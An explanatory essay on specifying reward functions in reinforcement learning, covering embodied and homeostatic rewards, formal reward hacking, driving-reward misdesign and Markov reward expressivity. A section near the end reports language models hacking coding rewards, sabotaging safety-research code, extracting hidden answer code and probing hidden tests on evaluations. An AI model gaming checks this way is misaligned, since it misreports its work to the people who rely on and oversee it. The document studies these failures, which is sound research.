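# Specifying reward functions in reinforcement learning, and what embodiment can contribute

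## What is a reward function, and what does it take to specify one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that get a high numerical score. The designer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that scores what happens, rather than instructions for each situation. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much of the score as possible. Programs trained this way have played backgammon and other board games, flown stratospheric balloons and controlled robots.

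Designers express their intentions through the reward function, and a poor one can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) uses "reward specification" to mean providing an agent with a reward function. Roy observes that many researchers never have to do this because they report results on established benchmarks that already include one. For someone building a system for practical use, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

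One proposal for reducing this work is to compute the reward from the agent's own bodily state. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents this way in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*. They claim that this "outsources" the complexity of the reward to the coupled dynamics of body and environment, so that a simple reward can lead to complex behaviour. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as complexity, so we first need to define some terms.

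### Agent, environment and return

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a number $r_t$, the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which can be a lookup table for a small problem but is usually a neural network for a walking robot.

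Both the agent's actions and their outcomes can be random. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Real robots rarely observe the whole state. They then have to act on partial observations, and two different states may look the same to them (Jiao, Ling and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Dive into Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems*).

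The agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the expected value of the return, a sum over all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. Because the sum includes future rewards, an agent may do well to give up reward now for more later, and an early move in backgammon can be good even though the only reward arrives at the end of the game. Many algorithms handle this by learning a value function, which predicts the return from each state.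 The agent learns the value function, but the designer supplies the reward function.

Reinforcement learning theory places few constraints on the reward function. Barto notes that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function that assigns a number to each state, or to each combination of state, action and next state. He considers this an advantage because the same algorithms then work whatever the source of the reward. The justification for relying on a single number is the reward hypothesis, which Sutton and Barto (2018) state in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of one received number. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer still has to find it.

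### Outside the learner, inside the body

Textbook diagrams usually show the agent and the environment as two boxes, with an arrow for actions running from the agent to the environment and arrows for states and rewards running back. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* justifies placing the reward in the environment with the general rule that anything the agent cannot change at will is outside the agent. The computation of reward has to be outside because it defines the task. If the agent could rewrite its reward, it could give itself any score without learning anything.

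Taken literally, the diagram suits a board game better than an animal, because nothing in the outside world sends a rat a numerical reward when it eats. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) therefore adds a second panel beside the usual one, splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the organism, and the internal environment contains the parts of the organism other than the learner. The "critic", the paper's name for whatever computes the reward, is in the internal environment. A pat on the head is an external event, but it becomes reward only after the internal environment has processed it.

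On this view, the agent is the component of the animal or robot that learns from reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues changed the terms to match in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper with the same main title. They called the agent's outputs "decisions" because the muscles, which act on the world, are part of the internal environment. They called rewards "reward signals" because psychologists use "reward" for objects and events such as food. They add that these changes don't materially alter the framework. The critic can therefore be both outside the learner and inside the body, so the two placements are compatible.

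*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) draws the contrast more sharply in a two-panel figure. The left panel shows general reinforcement learning, with the reward on the environment's side and no explicit body. The right panel shows homeostatic reinforcement learning, where the body is a separate part and the reward arises inside it when the agent brings its bodily variables closer to target levels. The paper says that the general setting completely ignores the rich dynamics of a body. That is a fair description of the usual diagram, but it overstates the limits of the mathematics. Barto had already written the state as a pair $s_t = (s^i_t, s^e_t)$, with an internal and an external part, and an ordinary reward function can depend on either.

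Whether the reward function is placed inside or outside the agent does affect what information it may use. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (Zahedi, Martius and Ay, 2018) bases its definitions of internal and external rewards on this difference. An external reward function may use any variable in the world, including those the agent has no sensor for, while an internal one may use only the agent's sensor, actuator and controller signals. In a simulator, a designer can easily reward a robot for its exact distance from a charging station. An internal reward is limited to what the robot can measure, but the robot can therefore still compute it in a building that has no tracking system.

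Jiao and colleagues define an embodied agent as one that can sense and act only through a body, so the body's shape and the physics of its contact with the world limit what the agent can do. They caution that the lines between agent, body and environment are modelling choices that a researcher has to make case by case. For a bodily reward, the part of the body that matters most is its internal state, which consists of regulated variables such as energy, water or temperature. The agent's sensing of these variables is called interoception, a term that *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) borrows from physiology. It differs from proprioception, the sensing of posture and joint angles, and from exteroception, the sensing of the outside world. In the simulated four-legged animal of Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, the policy receives 27 proprioceptive numbers, 40 exteroceptive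 ones and only 2 interoceptive ones, which are the levels of two nutrients.

### What counts as a complex specification

Specification complexity is how much a designer has to state, tune or supply before the reward produces the intended behaviour. People use the idea in at least three senses, and a reward can be simple in one sense but laborious in another.

The most obvious measure is the length of the reward's description. Chentanez and colleagues give the example of backgammon, where the designer can give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This description is short because the rules of backgammon already define a win. If the designer had to write those rules as well, the description would run to pages.

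One can also count a reward function's terms and weights. Zahedi and colleagues note that rewards for robots are often sums, with one term for fast movement, for example, and another for low energy consumption. Each term needs a weight, and the ratio between these two weights determines how much speed the robot will give up to save a unit of energy. The reward in the nutrition study by Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues fits on one line, but it has a bodily term with a weight of 100, a posture term with a weight of 0.005 and a motor effort term with a weight of 0.0005. The posture and effort terms are included to make training easier.

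Designers also revise the reward by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, change the reward and train again. Some rounds address slow learning, and others address reward hacking, where the agent scores high on the written reward but fails to do what the designer meant. The final formula doesn't show this work. For example, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues took their posture and effort weights from a preliminary study, and the printed values don't show how many others were tried. These revisions probably take the most work in practice, and that work is the hardest to compare between papers because authors seldom report it.

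All three quantities concern the reward. The complexity of the controller, the policy that the agent has to learn, is a separate matter. Zahedi and colleagues offer a clean example in the cart-pole swing-up, a standard problem in which a motor pushes a cart back and forth to swing a hinged pole upright and keep it balanced. With $x$ as the cart's distance from the centre and $\vartheta$ as the pole's angle from vertical, their task reward is

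$$r = \begin{cases} 2 - |x| & \text{if } |\vartheta| < 5^\circ \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward function takes two lines and is easy to check at a glance. The controller is a neural network that turns the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole into a force. To train it, Zahedi and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of updates, testing four versions of the policy in each round for up to 20 simulated seconds. They deliberately chose a reward that gives no guidance while the pole hangs down. A short reward like this can require more training. A designer who wanted faster learning could add a term for raising the pole, but that would make the reward longer and add another weight to set.

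Zahedi and colleagues cite good evidence that the constraints of body and environment can allow a simpler controller and so shrink the space that a learning algorithm has to search. That claim is about policies, whereas Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues' claim about outsourcing is about rewards. A body could make walking easy to learn and still leave the designer with a long list of reward terms and weights. It could also allow a one-line reward but leave a very hard control problem, as in the nutrition study, where the policy has to turn 69 input numbers into 8 joint torques 20 times a second.

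### A robot with two stores

Suppose a household robot carries two stores, electrical charge and coolant. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues list charging and temperature control among the conflicting demands on such a robot, along with housework and the replacement of parts. Let $e_t$ be the level of charge and $w_t$ the level of coolant, each between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). Both drain at every step, and the robot refills them at two different stations:

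$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \delta_e + \rho_e I_e(t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \delta_w + \rho_w I_w(t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss per step and $\rho$ the gain per step at the right station. The indicator $I_e(t)$ equals 1 while the robot stands at the charger and 0 otherwise, and $I_w(t)$ does the same for the coolant station. Neither store can be filled past its capacity. If either runs empty, the robot stops permanently and collects no further reward. The equations follow the form that Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues used for two nutrients. In their simplest version, each nutrient fell by 0.00015 per step and a piece of food restored 0.1, which lasted about 670 steps, or about 33 seconds of simulated time.

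The designer wants the robot to look after both stores. A natural first attempt gives a reward of 1 for every step at either station. Suppose the stations are 20 steps apart, and the robot is at the charger with exactly 20 steps of coolant left. If it stays, it collects a discounted reward of $(1-\gamma^{20})/(1-\gamma)$ before it stops. If it leaves, it collects nothing for 20 steps and at most $\gamma^{20}/(1-\gamma)$ after that. Leaving can be better only if $\gamma^{20} > 1/2$, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.966. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the best policy is to sit at the charger until the coolant is gone. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification, even though it looks like a technical setting of the algorithm.

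Something similar seems to have come up in experiments. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues found that a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour. Such a reward does not depend on how much food the body needs.

The designer might therefore reward the levels themselves, with $r_t = e_t + w_t$. The reward now reflects the robot's needs, but a surplus in one store can offset a shortage in the other. A robot with full charge and almost no coolant scores the same as one with both stores half full, although the first is about to stop and the second is fine.

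A third attempt charges the robot for shortfalls:

$$r_t = -p_e\,[e_t < \theta_e] \;-\; p_w\,[w_t < \theta_w] \;-\; m\,[\text{moving}] \;-\; F\,[\text{stopped}].$$

Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, except that the last penalty applies only once, when the robot stops. The thresholds $\theta_e$ and $\theta_w$ define when a level counts as low. The ratio of $p_e$ to $p_w$ determines which store the robot refills first when both are low and the stations lie in opposite directions. The penalty $m$ discourages unnecessary driving, but if it is too large, the robot will let its levels stay low to avoid the trip. The penalty $F$ is needed because all the other terms are negative. Without it, a stopped robot would receive no further penalties, so letting a store run out could be the policy with the highest total reward.

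This reward can work, although it still has no term for the housework itself. It has four terms, and the designer must choose six numbers besides the discount factor, probably using several training runs to find out which are wrong. A third store, such as a water tank for mopping, would add a term, a threshold and a weight, and the designer would have to check the old weights against the new one.

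Engineers have long had a more systematic option. Barto describes motivational systems for artificial agents that monitor variables such as power, fuel and temperature and turn the reduction of a need directly into reward. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues work in this tradition. For the two-store robot, their approach would replace the list of shortfall penalties with a single quantity, the drive, which measures how far the two levels are from the set points the robot is built to maintain. The robot would earn reward whenever the drive falls. The designer would still choose the set points and how heavily to weight a lack of coolant relative to a lack of battery charge, while the drain and refill equations would determine when a trip to either station is worthwhile. Those equations describe the battery and cooling system in a physical robot, but in a simulation the designer has to write them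 too.

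## Why do written reward functions produce unintended behaviour?

Each reward that failed on the two-store robot was a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designer wanted, that differed from the goal in a way that mattered. Strong optimisation, a missing condition or a badly chosen weight can expose such a difference. Designers also create new differences when they add hints to a reward that is too rare to learn from.

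### When the score and the goal come apart

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game in which the boat, instead of following the track, spun in circles to collect "powerups" that earned it points. Points are probably a fair measure of progress when someone plays the game normally, but they stop being a fair measure when an algorithm searches for whatever behaviour earns the most points.

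A reward can therefore look sound early in training and fail later. Skalse and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which the proxy reward at first rose together with the true reward, which is the score the designer would give if they could specify exactly what they wanted. Then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of them, Pan and colleagues wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

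A reward function that has worked for years can also fail when the learning algorithm improves, because a better algorithm may find a fault that weaker ones never reached. In Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated runner, one group's agent discovered a way of cartwheeling that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

### The formal definition of a hackable reward

Skalse and colleagues were the first to define hacking formally. They fix an environment and a set of policies that the agent might learn, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

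$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from a policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ can increase the proxy reward $J_1$ while decreasing the true reward $J_2$. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, this proxy is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more counted room, which is worth as much to the owner as the kitchen it might leave dirty.

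This second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Choosing the policy with the slightly higher proxy score would leave the kitchen uncleaned.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

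$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Each reward function then has one direction in which return rises fastest. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, it can move its point a little in any direction that the environment's rules permit. When two reward functions have different directions of increase, some small move raises one return and lowers the other. An unhackable pair must therefore either rank all policies identically or include a reward function that gives every policy the same return. Neither kind of proxy is much use, since the first is as hard to write as the true reward and the second teaches nothing.

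The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each set leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this last condition, correcting the original statement of the result.

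The theorem guarantees only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Training may never find that change, and the loss may be small. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. An agent that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would be an example, though Skalse and colleagues note that this is very unlikely. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

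*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers work. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a cleaning robot that neglects the kitchen is hacking only if it leaves the owner worse off than the base policy would.

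### Missing conditions and wrong weights

A designer writing a reward function for driving has many things to remember. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Anything the designer omits has no effect on the reward, so if the function rewards progress but leaves out the passengers' experience, the agent may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

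A designer who includes every condition must still decide how to weight them. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses $C$ if it crashes. Staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores $5 - C$, so if $C$ is below 5, crashing scores higher than staying parked. A penalty of 10 makes that crash score lower than staying parked, but a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres on average still breaks even. To require a million kilometres between collisions, the designer would need a penalty of about a million, which few people would guess from the formula.

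Knox and colleagues ran this kind of check on 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 10 of which they studied closely, mostly by writing to the authors for missing details. Only one of the 10 had fully stated its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. For nine of the 10, they could estimate the return of a car that stays parked and of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of those nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

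They then asked how much risk each reward function would tolerate. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds rather than ending in a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

In the example with a penalty of 10, this gives $p = 1/3$, so a policy that crashes on two trips out of three scores the same on average as never leaving. Knox and colleagues converted each paper's value into kilometres per collision and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

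A designer might choose a small collision penalty because the car crashes often early in training, and a heavy penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the right penalty for this purpose changes as the car improves, while the task stays the same. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it during training until it reaches the value that describes acceptable driving. The designer then has to choose a schedule for raising the penalty as well as its final value.

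### Sparse rewards and the hints that replace them

The most faithful reward is often the simplest, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This is called a sparse reward, and it gives the agent no information until it succeeds by accident. If success takes one exact sequence of ten actions, with six possible actions at each step, an agent acting at random will find it about once in 60 million attempts. Every other attempt scores 0, so the algorithm doesn't favour a near miss over standing still. Driving has a similar difficulty because much of a trip's value depends on how it ends, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered.

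Designers usually respond with shaping, adding extra reward to speed up learning. This goes against the standard advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, for not changing lanes or for steering straight. These behaviours are usually good but occasionally bad. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars did not take the best line around a track, partly because the reward favoured the centre.

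In an extreme case, the agent learns to pursue the hint instead of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested reward functions written by a language model, including one for DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must open a locked door to reach a goal. This function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but completing the task only about 5 per cent of the time. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, fifty steps forward would give as much. The paper also found hints that were too small to affect learning, although these were rare. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely had this guarantee.

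### How experts choose the numbers

Designers usually settle all these choices by trial and error. Those who designed the rewards in eight driving papers all told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted weights or terms until the trained agent behaved acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

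Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and anyone whose agent finished in the top ten earned a small bonus.

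The task, called Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants wrote the reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added hints, and on average they tried 4.1 different reward functions.

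Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so a learning algorithm could not have caused any failures. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore written a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout.

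One participant's reward shows how a sensible-looking ranking of states can produce unintended behaviour. It gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays at the water, hungry and drinking, earns about 0.45 per step. On a rough calculation for the 4 × 4 grid, an agent that goes to the food and returns to the water whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.65 per step if the food is three steps away. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty before arriving on about 61 per cent of trips and has to turn back, so travelling earns only about 0.4. The best policy in that layout is to stay at the water and never eat.

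83 per cent of participants chose their reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises the sum. Booth and colleagues consider this mismatch the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Trial and error also produced rewards that suited only one algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion for overfitting is easy to meet, because the discarded reward had to do better with only one of the three. Separate computer experiments give stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were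 almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. A designer who changes the discount factor may therefore have to choose the reward again.

The study covered one toy problem, and most participants were students with limited time. Experienced engineers with more time might do better, but they would usually have to set many more than four numbers and would rarely have an exact statement of the goal to check the result against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a partial substitute by measuring how closely a reward function's ranking of sets of behaviour matches a person's.

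### Reward hacking in large language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train large language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing correct code, and an agent that can edit files or search a computer has many ways to pass without writing correct code. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that mid-sized open models from three families, trained in one such coding environment, ended up hacking the reward at rates of 45 to 50 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models. On a test of tool use, the base version exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and the version tuned by reinforcement learning in 13.9 per cent. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from one model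 family and one test.

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined how learning to hack rewards affects a model's wider behaviour. Researchers gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it in coding environments taken from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to hack the environments and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The environments rewarded the same hacks in both versions, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned.

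Hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

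METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures (its standard practice), more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them. The last estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, wide because little data remained on the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its evaluators faced a version of the reward designer's problem, because the score depended on a rule about which solutions to accept.

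Several groups have since built tests that deliberately offer shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) placed known loopholes in machine learning tasks and judged 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, left existing solutions where agents could find them. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), cheating rates at launch ranged from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6. Rates also varied greatly by task, with one Anthropic model cheating in 5 per cent of certain game tasks and in 100 per cent of those involving reports and complex questions.

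Newer models do better on some tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives a CheatBench rate of 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the same model scored 4.1 per cent on a separate tracker from the startup Gray Swan, where rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such results into one rate, because each depends on the tasks, the opportunities to cheat and who decides what counts as cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) write in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so they plant loopholes whose use a program can detect.

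These tests provide less evidence about the wording of rewards than one might infer from their headline numbers. They measure how a finished model behaves, and the score it tries to maximise during the test is not the reward used to train it. Developers rarely publish their training rewards in full, so outsiders can't trace a cheating rate to a missing condition or a bad weight in the reward.

The tests show that misunderstanding is often not the cause. In *BAITBENCH*, agents frequently submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid, and prompts that stressed validity lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. METR also thinks that a task's wording influences how often models cheat. Better instructions may therefore reduce the problem, but they don't change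 the reward. A developer can tell a model not to cheat and still reward it for cheating if the program that checks the answer doesn't detect it.

For training, the quality of the check may therefore matter more than the wording of the rule. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this view. OpenAI lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among its alignment improvements, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed the data used in earlier training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the grading changes.

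## Which tasks can a reward function express, and what does memory add?

Even a careful designer will fail if no reward function can express the task. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Some simple tasks can't be expressed this way, but many of them can once the state includes a record of the relevant past.

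### What it means to express a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to a learning agent through a reward function alone. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal, with every other policy earning less. The second is an ordering of policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. The third is an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A reward function expresses a task if the returns it produces from the starting state meet the designer's requirements. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

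The result depends on these definitions of a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can always express a task defined as a single deterministic policy. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. But writing that reward means listing the right action in every state, and a designer who could do that would not need to train an agent. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training may produce.

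### A task that no Markov reward fits

Abel and colleagues' main counterexample has two states and two actions. As an illustration, suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall. In each room it either mops or vacuums, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The owner wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which.

Let $R(K,a)$ be the reward for using tool $a$ in the kitchen and $R(H,b)$ the reward for using tool $b$ in the hall. If the robot starts in the kitchen and always makes the same choice in each room, its return is

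$$V(a,b) = \frac{R(K,a) + \gamma R(H,b)}{1-\gamma^2},$$

because each room comes round every two steps. With $m$ for mopping and $v$ for vacuuming, it follows that

$$V(m,v) + V(v,m) = V(m,m) + V(v,v).$$

Each side contains all four rewards once, so the two sums are equal whatever numbers the designer picks. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward can express this task. The owner's opinion of mopping the hall depends on what the robot did in the kitchen, but the reward for mopping the hall has to be the same either way. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition rule doesn't help.

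The same equation shows why exact ties are hard to arrange. Suppose the owner now accepts anything except vacuuming both rooms. If the three acceptable policies must earn the same return, the fourth must earn it too. If the three only need to earn more than the fourth, the designer can reward vacuuming less than mopping in each room.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting they tried. Expressible sets became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. An everyday example of an inexpressible task is a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

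When a suitable Markov reward exists, a computer can find it efficiently. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts, so Alice's requirements become linear inequalities that a standard algorithm can solve or show to be unsolvable. But the algorithm needs the environment's exact transition rule. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. So a designer who doesn't know which environment the robot will work in may be unable to write one reward function for it.

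### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what has to be true of a goal for a reward to capture it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They start with four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in decision theory:

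- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: a preference for $A$ over $B$ survives when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome $C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number and ranks gambles by their average utility. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ is then the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. This reward depends on the whole history, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

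For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Put the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures, $A$ and $B$. The difference between them may shrink, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. An earlier event can make the difference between two futures matter less, but it can't reverse which one is better. The cleaning robot's owner has preferences that break this condition, because the owner wants the hall vacuumed if the robot has mopped the kitchen, but mopped if it has vacuumed the kitchen.

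If a goal breaks only the fifth condition, adding memory to the state can let a reward function represent it. But even a reward based on the whole history won't represent a goal that breaks any of the first four.

### Risk and competing goals

A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a curved function to the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can't get the same effect by rewriting a Markov reward. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no new Markov reward can have, for example, the logarithm of the old return as its return. There are exceptions in particular environments, but a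 designer has to know the environment in detail to use them.

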